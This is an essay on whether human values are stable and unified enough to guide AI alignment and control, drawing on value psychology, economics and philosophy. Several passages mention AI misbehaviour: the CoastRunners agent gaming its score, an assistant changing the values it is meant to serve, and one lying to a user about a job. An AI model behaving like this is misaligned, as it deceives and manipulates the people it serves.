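# Are human values stable enough to guide the control of AI, and is there one concept of values?

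## What is asked, and why control is thought to need stable values

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit a chosen target. Researchers and companies often name human values as that target. They hope that a capable system that pursues what people value will stay safe even when nobody can check its every step. Such plans tend to assume that people have lasting values that explain what they do, and that the word "values" refers to one thing. Both assumptions can be disputed, as an ordinary life can show.

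Suppose a woman of twenty-five hands her money, diary and correspondence to an AI assistant. She wants to travel, cares a great deal about her career and has no interest in children, so she tells the assistant to steer her away from anything that would tie her down. At thirty-two she emigrates, and at thirty-six, after long hesitation, she adopts a child. By forty-five she puts the child before almost everything and turns down work that would keep her from home. She is then offered a well-paid post abroad. The assistant still has the original instruction and a record of twenty years of her choices. Should it follow the values she had when she gave the instruction, or those she has now, when she has to live with the result? Should it also consider the values she may have at sixty-five?

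The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses adoption and emigration as choices of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a blog post for Open for Debate that draws on an earlier book. The usual advice is to consider how likely each outcome is and how much one values it, but this gives no clear answer when the choice itself will change one's values. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. Future selves get some weight because they bear the consequences, and past selves may get some if they made sacrifices, but how much each should get remains open. An AI assistant can set these weights by accident. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that learns only from a user's past preferences gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

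### Values, preferences and alignment targets

A person's values are what that person treats as important or worth pursuing. A preference is narrower because it ranks one option above another, and a person shows it in a choice or states it when asked. The young woman's love of independence is a value, and her preference for a one-year lease over a mortgage could have come from that value or from thrift. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers used values, goals and preferences interchangeably when describing what to align with. They suggest distinguishing the three, with values as the most general, goals as what values become in a particular context, and preferences as priorities among options, given a person's values and goals.

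An alignment target is whatever the designers intend the system to be aligned with, and values are only one candidate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as revealed by behaviour, preferences if the person were informed and rational, interests, and values. The choice of target matters for the woman with the job offer. An assistant that kept to her instruction would have argued against the adoption. One that followed her recent behaviour would now decline the post for her, and one that served her interests might consider her pension and urge her to accept the post. By "values" Gabriel means beliefs about what one morally ought to do, which is not quite what a psychologist's questionnaire measures. Some philosophers conclude that the word expresses several sound concepts,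 none of which is the real one.

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from their choices, statements or feedback. It commonly stores the result as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the system tries to maximize. AI control, in the broad sense used here, means any way of ensuring that an AI system does what people want or would accept, including giving it suitable aims. Some researchers use the term only for safeguards meant to work even if the system's aims are bad.

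### Four things "stable" can mean

Kanwal and Tran (2026) write in *Constructive Alignment* that much AI research "quietly assumes" that preferences are stable and stored in the head. But a value can be stable in several ways. It can last over time, so that a person holds at forty-five what she held at twenty-five. It can hold across situations, guiding her at the office and at home, whether she is rested or exhausted. It can resist influence from friends, advertisers or an AI assistant. It can also survive reflection, meaning that she would still hold it if she had full information and thought carefully. The values that pass this last test are her idealised values.

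A value can be stable in one way and not in another. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) describes an employee who values honesty and whose manager says to keep something from a client during negotiations. According to the paper, people make such compromises but tend to return to their values over longer periods, so a lapse in one situation is poor evidence that someone has lost a value. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who, after a life of misfortune and few opportunities, come to want little because they expect little. Such a want could last a lifetime and hold in every situation, yet change if the person reflected on it for an hour with better information. The woman's devotion to her child, by contrast, did not exist twenty years ago but might survive any amount of reflection.

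Which kind of stability an AI system needs depends on its job. If engineers train an assistant once and people use it for ten years, the users' values have to last that long. If it learns from their shopping and then advises on surgery, their values must hold across situations. Kanwal and Tran give a reason for caution here, which is that people judge a medical treatment more favorably when it is described by its survival rate than by its death rate. If an assistant talks with its user every day, the user's values must also withstand its influence, since it could succeed at its task by changing the values it is meant to serve. Stability under reflection matters most when a system acts on a large scale or irreversibly and nobody can object in time.

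### The argument from stable values to control

Written out in full, the case for value learning as a means of control runs like this:

1. Each person has a limited set of values, far simpler to describe than the whole of that person's mind.
2. The set lasts.
3. It explains the person's choices.
4. An AI system can learn it from what the person does and says.
5. It is good enough to act on.
6. So an AI system aimed at it will do what the person wants or would accept, and stays under control.

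If a person's values were not a limited set, an AI system could learn them only by copying the person's brain. If they did not last, the system would act on values the person no longer held. If they did not explain the person's choices, the system could not infer them from those choices.

Psychology gives some support to the idea of a limited set of values (premise 1). Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people across cultures organise what matters to them around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Most of the papers McKinlay and colleagues reviewed took their account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is of this type and is easy to put into a machine. But a short list of labels is not enough to determine what a system should do. The label "benevolence", for example, does not specify who should benefit or what may be given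 up to help them. Sceptics go further and hold that "human values" is only a description observers apply to behaviour, and that nothing in the mind corresponds to it.

The natural test of whether values last (premise 2) is to survey the same people again years later. Over a much shorter span, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a single available kidney. Each session held 60 comparisons and repeated six of them twice. The patients differed in eight respects, including number of dependants, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over two weeks at most, departed from their own usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues take the link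 with difficulty as a sign that the changes were not just random noise, but it is a weak sign, because a person who is nearly indifferent between two patients will also waver by chance. The answers are also preferences, and someone can waver over a hard case while caring as much as before about fairness or years of life saved.

Whether values explain choices (premise 3) can be tested by studies that compare the values people profess with what they do, and by experiments that change the situation and observe how behaviour changes. Kanwal and Tran describe a loose connection, in which values shape broad patterns of choice but don't determine each choice. They say short-term wants often conflict with values, as when people plan to wait for a larger reward but take the smaller one when the time comes.

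A loose connection makes learning harder (premise 4), but learning would be difficult even with a tight one. Gabriel explains that, at any moment, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. The woman who declines the post abroad may be protecting her child's schooling, or she may dread flying or doubt that she could do the job. To choose among these explanations, a system needs assumptions about how rational she is, and those are controversial. Behaviour also reveals little about what people value in situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies. The kidney study suggests that instability adds to the problem. Keswani and colleagues trained models on part of each participant's answers and tested them on the rest. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for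 those who were steady in both.

No survey can show that people's values are good enough to act on (premise 5), because what people value is a separate question from what anyone ought to do. Gabriel's worries are about preferences in particular. People want things that harm them, they want to interfere with or hurt others, and some want too little because they have grown used to deprivation. Evidence about what influences people's values is still relevant to the premise, because a person has less reason to want a value served if an advertiser or the assistant itself instilled it.

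The best-known version of the final step to control comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, which start out uncertain what those preferences are, and which treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty is meant to give a machine a reason to yield when a person objects, since the objection is information about an objective it may have wrong. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell expects such machines to be more "controllable, and deferential". However, that reason weakens if the machine grows confident. A machine that had become confident about the preferences of the woman of twenty-five would have little reason to defer to her at forty-five unless it also allowed for her preferences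 to change.

Even if we grant all five premises, the conclusion also requires that the system really adopt the values it was meant to adopt. Gabriel recalls an agent that engineers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and that went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. But control may not require premises this strong. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception of value alignment, which ties a system to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which seeks the best scheme for a whole society. Almost nobody at any age wants to be maimed or to lose a child, so a system that reliably avoided such things would be largely under control even if it knew little about how the woman's priorities had shifted. The more the system is supposed to decide on a person's behalf, the more stable values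 need to be.

### Two routes to control

Russell's plan aims the machine at values that people already have. Another approach is to put values into the AI system so that they guide it regardless of what its user wants at the time. Askell and Carlsmith set out this approach in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They want the model to be honest, to care about the people it deals with and to apply good judgment to cases that no rule covers. An earlier constitution relied more on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026).

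The two routes require different things to be stable. A value-learning assistant should change its conduct once it has good evidence that the woman has changed, so its conduct depends on her values and on how well the system tracks them. An assistant with values of its own might tell her frankly that she is taking the job for the wrong reasons, whether she is twenty-five or forty-five. Its honesty and care must then stay stable in unfamiliar situations and when users try to argue it out of them. Human change still matters, because people choose which values to put in and may regret the choice. Askell and Carlsmith expect parts of their own document to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". Training could also leave a model with harmful values, and without oversight, a stable but flawed value would be dangerous. They therefore rank not undermining human oversight above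 the model's other ethical commitments, so that control does not depend on good values alone.

### Whether researchers make these assumptions

This report should examine premises that researchers actually hold. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for the theory of values implicit in the research. They began with four highly cited papers that helped to establish the practice of training AI systems on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. They drew 576 papers from the work published between 2016 and 2024 that cites those four, sorted them by number of citations, removed those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Five co-authors did the annotation, with two reading each paper and answering 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines value, whether it treats values as measurable, and whether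 it takes them to be preferences or principles.

By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% started from principles, and 53% treated values as static. The starting point probably raises the figure for preferences, since papers that cite work on learning from preferences are likely to use them. The figure is still good evidence about the most influential line of alignment research up to 2024, and the annotators agreed on the question about preferences 85.5% of the time. They agreed on whether a paper defined value 75.1% of the time.

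The figure for static values is much less reliable. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures they list average about 70%, and the question of whether values are static or dynamic has the lowest, 51.0%. Their index of agreement corrected for chance is 0.02 for this question, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The wording of the categories may be part of the problem. A paper counted as "dynamic" if values in it could change over time or between situations, which combines two kinds of stability. It counted as "static" if it left change unexplained, so a paper that didn't discuss change could be counted as treating values as fixed.

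Other researchers do discuss change. McKinlay and colleagues, whose search ended in November 2023, found enough on the subject to give it a separate category. They distinguish shifts of context, which can alter the relevant values from one decision to the next, from slower changes in who uses a system and what those people want, and from changes in a whole society over years or centuries. Duelling is their example of the slowest kind. People still understand honour as a value, but many countries now forbid duelling to defend it.

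## The view that stable values lie beneath changing wants

The history of duelling also supplies an argument for stability. People still cared about honour after they gave up duelling as a way of defending it. Anyone who wants a stable target for AI can likewise look for something that stayed the same beneath an individual's changing wants. The woman who wanted no children at twenty-five and puts her child first at forty-five may all along have wanted a life of her own choosing, or a close bond with someone, and only changed her mind about where to find it.

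Psychologists, economists and philosophers have proposed candidates for this lasting layer. A candidate is useful to the designer of an assistant only if evidence could count against it and it is detailed enough to settle questions such as whether the assistant should urge her to take the post abroad. It is hard for a value to meet both conditions and also stay the same for forty years, because more general values survive a change of life more easily but settle fewer questions.

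### Guiding principles that hold across situations

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as "an enduring belief" that some way of acting, or some final state of affairs, is preferable to its opposite. The definition comes from his book *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), as quoted in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. But a definition cannot make beliefs endure. If the woman's belief in independence fades, one can say that she lost a value or that it never was one, and with the second answer, no evidence could count against the theory. Rokeach himself left room for change. He called values only "relatively stable", as Bardi and Goodwin note in *Dual Route to value change*, although psychologists have since emphasized the stability.

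*Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recounts that Shalom Schwartz started from Rokeach's survey, in which people rank 18 end-states and 18 ways of behaving. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. A value is a standard for judging many things, whereas an attitude concerns a particular thing, such as a tax or a neighbour. Schwartz derives ten values from three needs that every society has to meet: people's bodily needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the need of groups to survive. Conformity, for example, is one of the ten because groups fall apart when nobody restrains harmful impulses.

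| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society |
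| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

The list forms a circle, so universalism, the last value, sits next to self-direction, the first. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and one action can often serve both. A promotion, for example, may bring both success and authority. Values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who seeks novelty will find it hard to keep up old customs, and someone intent on personal success has less time to help others. Schwartz (2022) describes such conflicts as near-universal.

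The evidence for the circle is good. Schwartz reports support from samples in 67 nations, and *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values* (2022) found that a finer version with 19 values followed the predicted order across 49 cultural groups. In 18 countries, local researchers added items they thought were missing from the survey. These all fitted into the existing ten values, though Schwartz grants that no test could prove the list complete. The circle also yields predictions about opinions. If an opinion is most common among people who prize one value, it should become steadily less common among those who prize values further away in either direction round the circle. In a European survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who prioritized tradition and conformity tended to disagree, while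 those who prioritized hedonism and universalism tended to agree.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four questionnaires for measuring values. In the oldest, respondents read a list of abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", pick the most and least important, and rate the rest against those on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). This assumes that people have already put their values into words. The later questionnaires avoid that assumption by having respondents read short portraits, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and say how much the person described is like them. Researchers usually then compare each value with the respondent's other values, because a choice between competing values depends on which is more important to that person.

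These instruments measure populations better than individuals. The version in the European Social Survey takes two to five minutes and has about two items for each value. Its average reliability, a measure of how closely answers to the items for one value agree, is 0.57 out of a perfect 1. The newest version has 57 items and reaches 0.77. The number of values is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz regards the circle as continuous, like the spectrum of colours, so researchers may divide it into four, ten or nineteen values to suit their purpose. Analysts could tell all ten values apart in 80% of the samples that answered the newest questionnaire, but in only 30% of those that answered the oldest.

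The finding that holds across cultures concerns the structure of values, meaning how they relate to one another. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* distinguishes this structure from a person's hierarchy, the order of importance in which that person puts values. A nun and a stockbroker share the structure, so an assistant needs the hierarchy to tell which of them it is serving. Schwartz expects hierarchies to adapt to circumstances. People mostly come to care more about what they can attain and less about what is out of reach. But security, and power in the sense of material well-being, matter more to people who lack them. Parents of young children have to avoid risky activities, which limits their pursuit of stimulation. The theory therefore leads us to expect shifts like the woman's, from novelty towards home and family. Measuring how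 large such shifts usually are takes surveys that follow the same people over years.

The questionnaires also cannot establish that values hold across situations, because their questions leave out specific situations. Schwartz deliberately left them out to fit the definition of values, and acknowledges that a person's priorities at work or with family may vary around their general ones. Researchers can measure priorities in a particular setting by changing the instructions. A general priority is then something like an average, and an AI assistant that manages only a person's office diary might do better with that person's work priorities.

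Defenders can reply that values change in an orderly way. *The Structure of Value Change* reports that when one value becomes more important to a person, compatible values tend to rise with it and conflicting ones tend to fall. People who had been through more life-changing events changed more, and age made little difference once the analysis accounted for those events. An assistant could use this pattern to infer one change from another. If the woman has become much more concerned with safety, it should treat her old appetite for risk as less certain, even before she mentions it. The pattern is useful and testable, but it is a stable fact about how people change, and the assistant still has to find out what she values now.

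### Fixed tastes and changing skills

Economists usually take tastes as given and leave their origins to others. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no arguing about tastes"), made the bolder proposal that economists treat tastes as fixed over time and much the same in everyone. They read the title to mean that people don't argue about tastes for the same reason they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are "the same to all men". On this view, when behaviour changes, the economist has to look for a change in incomes or prices, where prices include the time and skill that things require of a person.

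To explain how stable values can lie beneath changing wants, Stigler and Becker distinguish what people buy from what they ultimately want. For example, people combine concert tickets, time and know-how to produce the appreciation of music. Stigler and Becker call these ultimate objects of desire commodities. A commodity has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is the cost to a person of producing one more unit.

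Their main example starts from a remark by the economist Alfred Marshall, that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker write a person's satisfaction as U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. This function never changes. Appreciation depends on the time spent listening, t, and on "music capital", S, which is the training and experience that a listener has built up:

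M = M(t, S)

More listening time or a better-trained ear (a higher S) increases appreciation, and a listener with a better-trained ear gets more from each hour. Past appreciation and education both add to S, so someone who listens to music today needs less time tomorrow to get the same enjoyment.

Suppose appreciation equals hours multiplied by capital, and an hour of the listener's time is worth $20. At age twenty her capital is 1, so a unit of appreciation takes an hour and costs $20. By forty her capital is 4, so the same unit takes fifteen minutes and costs $5. She consumes more appreciation because its price has fallen by three quarters. Whether she also spends more time on music depends on how much her consumption rises. If she now wants eight units instead of one, she listens for two hours instead of one. If she wants only two units, she needs just half an hour, so she listens less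 than she did at twenty but still gets more appreciation. Stigler and Becker add that early listening is partly an investment. It builds capital that she will draw on for years, so a young listener has reason to put in more time than the immediate pleasure would justify.

Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose reduces the user's capacity for later euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. A user who still wants nearly as much euphoria when it is harder to get will take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria, though the user's tastes never change. Stigler and Becker also count close contact with particular people among the things that can create a craving, so the account extends easily to the woman and her child. One could say that she always had the same taste for companionship, but that at twenty-five she had none of the skill or shared history that make a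 child's company rewarding, and by forty-five she had a great deal of both.

This account may redescribe her behavior without explaining it. Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an article critical of the proposal, points out that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla now would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker could answer that she has a constant taste for variety. Because nobody observes commodities directly, an answer of this sort is always available. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and near the end they call it "trivial" because it merely tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as they can.

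They defend the view by its results. An economist who can appeal to changes in taste can explain anything, whereas explanations based on price have to obey the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises. The view predicts that when a country's economy changes permanently, the young will change their habits more than the old, even if both have the same tastes, because older people have built up more skill in the old ways and have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones. It also predicts that a tax will reduce consumption a good deal for goods that are habit-forming in the way music is, but only slightly for goods like heroin.

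Such predictions could fail, so the method is testable. But when they succeed, they support the method more than the claim that tastes stay fixed. *Demand* (2011), a chapter on how people consume culture, cites Italian survey data showing that people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians keep to popular music. Accumulated skill would explain this. The data would also fit a rival theory that the chapter mentions, "learning by consuming", in which people discover through experience what they like, as well as the everyday idea that making music changes one's taste.

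Even if Stigler and Becker were right, their fixed tastes would be little use as an alignment target. If everyone shares the same tastes for life, an assistant cannot use them to decide how to treat the woman differently at forty-five than at twenty-five. It would have to rely on her skills, circumstances and beliefs, which have changed. Fixed tastes would not protect her from deception either. Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a supply of knowledge, "whether real or fancied", that persuades consumers they will get more of what they already wanted. On this account, an assistant that lied to her about the post abroad until she accepted it would have left her tastes unchanged.

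### Ends, means and values about change

Philosophers and AI researchers often distinguish between terminal values, which a person holds for their own sake, and instrumental values, which are means to something else. Instrumental values ought to change when the facts change. Someone who values a driving licence only because it gets her to work has no reason to care about it once she works from home. Rokeach used the same terms differently, calling end-states terminal values and ways of behaving instrumental values. He therefore listed honesty as instrumental, even though many people value it for its own sake.

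An argument that circulates on online forums about AI alignment builds on this. A person who values one thing for its own sake, and knows it, would refuse a treatment that would make her value something else. She has to judge the offer by her current values, and by those values a future in which she no longer pursues what matters is worse. It seems to follow that any value people are content to see change was never terminal, meaning held for its own sake. Most people expect their opinions about how to organise society to change as they learn more, and are glad of it. Their terminal value is therefore about how such opinions should change, perhaps in response to evidence and never to threats, rather than about a particular way of organising society. On this view, only terminal values, including those about how one's other values should change, have to stay fixed, and an AI system needs to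 be right only about them.

This view does make sense of some cases. At twenty-five, the woman might have said that if she ever came to want children, she hoped it would be because she had got to know some, not because her family had worn her down. She could have kept that wish through the adoption, and it would have given the assistant something definite to do, or at least to avoid.

The argument is much weaker as a general account of people. It describes what a fully consistent agent would want, and its proponents concede that real people let their values drift and often confuse their ends with their means. We can also test whether something is only a means by offering a substitute. Suppose the woman adopted to give her life more meaning. If the child were still just a means to that, she would be willing to swap the child for a vocation that supplied as much meaning or slightly more. But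 she would be appalled at the suggestion. The child has become an end for her, so her ends have changed.

A defender could appeal to a deeper value and say that her real end was always to love whatever she would come to love. But one could say this of anybody, whatever they did, and it would not have helped predict that she would adopt. Values about change can also change. At twenty-five she may have thought that people should stick to their plans, and at forty-five that they should let experience teach them. If some further value governs that shift, we can ask whether it is stable too. Even a value of this kind that does last would give little guidance about the job offer, because an assistant that respects whatever she learns from experience still has to know what she has learned.

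### What a person would value on reflection

People can also be mistaken about what matters to them, which suggests looking for stability in what they would value with a better understanding. David Lewis argued in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would go away does not value them. Conditions are ideal when a person imagines as fully and vividly as possible what the thing would be like.

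A disposition can exist without showing itself, as a glass is fragile even when nobody drops it. Similarly, there may be a stable fact about what the woman would value if she could fully imagine both the life abroad and the life at home, whatever she wants this month. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a related idea, coherent extrapolated volition, to machines. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act where their extrapolated wishes agreed. Whether this could serve as a design target in practice is a separate question.

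Idealisation has an intuitive appeal. If the woman once ruled out adoption because of a false belief about adopted children, correcting the belief would change her want, and it seems natural to say that the want had never reflected her values. Idealisation also explains why it is a mistake to take people at their word when hardship has led them to expect little.

Idealised values are not necessarily stable, because a person's dispositions can change over her life, just as a manufacturer can toughen glass. Reflection gives the woman one lifelong target only if she would reach the same values by reflecting at twenty-five as at forty-five. Yudkowsky's proposal also requires the wishes of different people to agree. Lewis left open whether everyone would value the same things under ideal conditions.

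### Whether reflection converges

Reflection can lead to different conclusions even when the facts and the rules of reasoning stay the same. Suppose the woman is considering the post abroad and holds three convictions. The strongest is that her child needs a settled home, the next is that she should make the most of her talent, and the weakest is that she should live near her ageing parents. The post would put her conviction about her talent in conflict with each of the other two. Her rule is to drop the weaker of two conflicting convictions.

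If she first weighs her talent against her duty to her parents, she drops the duty. She then weighs her talent against her child's settled home and drops the talent, so only the child's home remains. If she starts with her child's home and her talent, she drops the talent immediately. Nothing then conflicts with her duty to her parents, so she keeps it. She declines the post in both cases, but she would be happy to settle with her child in a quiet town far from her parents only if she had dropped her duty to them.

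A defender will say that her rule was a bad one. Under a better rule, she would restore her duty to her parents once the conviction that had displaced it was gone, and the two sequences would end in the same place. This is a good reply to the example, but it is less convincing for actual people, because reflection also changes the person who does it. Someone who spends a year with adoptive families and then a year working abroad will experience the second year differently from someone who did these things in reverse, and she cannot undo the first year to check whether the order mattered.

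The repair also required a choice between two rules of reflection, and that choice can't be made from facts alone. The same is true of choosing the conditions under which people are supposed to reflect. Even with full information about the post and her child, a person would still have to decide how much each mattered. So proponents tend to ask for more than information, such as calm, empathy or a vivid imagination, and each of these favours some values over others. Calm may well make people fairer, but it may also make them less angry at an injustice that deserves anger, so prescribing it is itself a value judgement.

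Letting the woman's own attitudes settle which conditions are right raises problems. If the right conditions are the ones she accepts now, she cannot be wrong about them, though she can be wrong about everything else. Her attitudes may also conflict. If the right conditions are the ones she would accept after ideal reflection, the definition is circular, because we would need to know what ideal reflection is before we could find out what she would accept. Her approval of the process afterward is not enough either, since people who join a cult usually approve of the way the cult taught them.

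Defenders sometimes draw hope from science, where investigators who start far apart often end up agreeing. But scientists study one world, whose facts have to fit together. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, draws on value pluralism to argue that truths about what is valuable may not fit together. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict by their nature, as liberty does with equality, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. When two beliefs about geography contradict each other, one of them is false and we have reason to look for the error, but when honesty and loyalty demand opposite things, there may be no error to find. Queloz quotes the philosophers David Wiggins and Bernard Williams, who denied that there was any "secret axiological ordering principle", meaning a hidden ranking of values that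 theorists could discover.

Queloz's argument is about truths in ethics and politics, and it has less force against the stability of one person's values. The woman could hold two conflicting values all her life without wavering in either, which is roughly what the conflicts in Schwartz's circle would lead us to expect. Pluralists also don't think that choosing between such values is arbitrary. Queloz explains that someone can have good reasons to put honesty before loyalty in a given case without a common unit for measuring both. But pluralism removes the assurance that reflection has only one correct outcome. If the woman puts her child first at forty-five and her work first at sixty-five, with everything else equal, neither choice has to be a mistake.

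Defenders can reply that nobody has carried out the reflection they describe, so the claim that it would diverge is a conjecture too. Different routes might also lead to the same conclusions about what matters most, even if they differ on details. In the example, both sequences kept the child's settled home, and it is hard to imagine any real reflection that would leave the woman indifferent to whether her child lived. Agreement on what matters most would be enough for Gabriel's minimalist conception of alignment.

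One could also idealise only a little, by correcting her plain errors of fact and letting her sleep on it. The result is still recognisably her, which gives her some reason to trust it. But it will stay close to what she currently wants, and so will change when her wants do. More thorough idealisation might give a steadier answer, if it converges at all. But that answer would come from a mind that knows vastly more than she does and may want things she cannot understand, and it isn't obvious why she should defer to it.

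### Uncertainty in place of a single set of values

Russell, whose plan for deferential machines depends on their being unsure what people want, thinks that people who worry about a single set of values misunderstand alignment research. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, had argued in an essay that humanity has no one conception of the good life for machines to follow. Gardels relays Russell's response in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell replied that he knows nobody in the field who believes in a universal set of values to put into a machine. He considers putting values in a mistake, because they are so hard to get exactly right and an error may be catastrophic.

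Russell uses "value" roughly as economists use "utility", to mean the degree to which a person wants anything at all, including pizza, but would rather speak of preferences to prevent confusion. A machine could learn a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth and try to predict "which life that person would prefer". Russell is less worried about moral dilemmas than Gardels is, because a machine could resolve most of them wrongly without causing a catastrophe, and the survival of the human race is not a dilemma.

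This is a strong answer to disagreement between people. It also makes the failure of reflection to converge less serious, since a machine that is unsure where the woman's reflection would end can avoid actions that would be terrible on any of the likely answers. It is less helpful with change within a life, because a model for each person still assumes that there is one thing about each person to model. The woman's ranking of whole lives reversed when she adopted, even though preferences between whole lives may seem deeper and steadier than preferences between jobs.

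Much therefore depends on what the machine is uncertain about. If it assumes that her preferences are unknown but fixed, it will treat every choice she has made since she was twenty-five as evidence of the same preferences. It has eleven years of choices from before the adoption and nine from after it, so it will probably estimate that she is moderately attached to her child, which was not true of her at any age. Its confidence in this estimate will grow with every year of data. A machine that allows for change will give more weight to her recent choices and will still have a reason to defer to her.

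## The view that values change and sometimes should

A machine that gives most weight to recent choices will act on a woman's new values after she becomes a mother. It will do the same if she becomes addicted to gambling because a gambling site has spent a year getting her to care about little except the next bet. To treat the two cases differently, its designers need a view about which changes in people's values deserve respect.

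In *1. Premise one*, the researcher Nora Ammann (2023) begins an argument that treats value change as part of the alignment problem. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* summarises her argument that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect which changes occur. So designers have to make sure that their systems neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. "Legitimate" here describes how a change came about, whether or not the new values are better than the old ones.

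### Why limited minds form new values

Ammann argues that human values are malleable because human minds are limited. Nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they have never considered and have no stance on. They have to take a stance to act, and taking one where they had none changes their values.

Ammann points out that if the stance was there all along and the situation only brought it out, the same would have to be true of every value a person comes to hold. An infant's mind would then already have to represent everything the adult will one day judge. In her example, a child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that violence stays rare only where the state has a monopoly of force. If experience decides between the two, the early hatred did not contain the adult value. Ammann therefore counts a change as genuine only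 if the person could have come to hold a different value.

Ammann describes three kinds of change. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one, as when Anna, who used to eat meat, changes her mind about the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. In development, a person gains a value without losing any, as when Bob, who has always prized courage, comes to prize compassion as well. In refinement, a value becomes more detailed. Clara used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out deceiving people without saying anything false. Ammann excludes behaviour that is merely forced, since someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has not come to care less about money. An assistant that learns from behaviour has to exclude it too, or it will mistake a job the woman accepted to pay off a debt for a sign of what she loves.

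The argument from new situations supports development and refinement better than replacement. It explains why Clara had to decide about misleading silences, but Anna had eaten meat for years and already had a stance on it. A critic might add that refinement only applies an old value to a new case, as a judge applies a statute to a machine its drafters never imagined. Ammann replies that Clara could reasonably have refined honesty in other directions, such as by making an exception for white lies or by asking whether people tell the truth gladly or only from duty. Whichever description is right, an assistant that knew only Clara's old idea of honesty could not have worked out the new one. But the old idea would still have been a rough guide to her conduct, whereas Anna's old shopping lists would have been a bad guide to hers.

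### How someone comes to value something new

People sometimes set out to acquire a value. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) explains it as a rational process of working to care about something new while understanding it only in part. Callard's chapter *Proleptic Reasons* gives the example of someone trying to learn to appreciate classical music. She cannot yet hear what is good in it, but she suspects the fault is hers. Her reason for going to concerts is "proleptic", meaning it anticipates a value she will grasp properly only later.

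*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson that can make such a project look impossible. Suppose the woman, at thirty-four, begins to spend weekends with a friend's children because she suspects she has missed something in family life. Her later devotion to a child either follows from what she already valued, in which case it isn't a new value, or it doesn't, in which case it happened to her and wasn't something she did. Approving of the new value in advance would not help, because she can only approve using values she already has. At most she would conclude that she ought to care about children, which is different from caring about them.

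Callard's solution is that the later self sets the standard. When the woman notices that she has been treating the weekends as a good deed, and senses that this misses the point, she is correcting herself by the values of someone she has not yet become. Her present desires still cause the later self to exist, so the future does not cause the past, but the later self's values determine whether those desires were on the right track. Callard allows that parents, teachers and lovers help, but as a rule they cannot do the work of changing her values for her.

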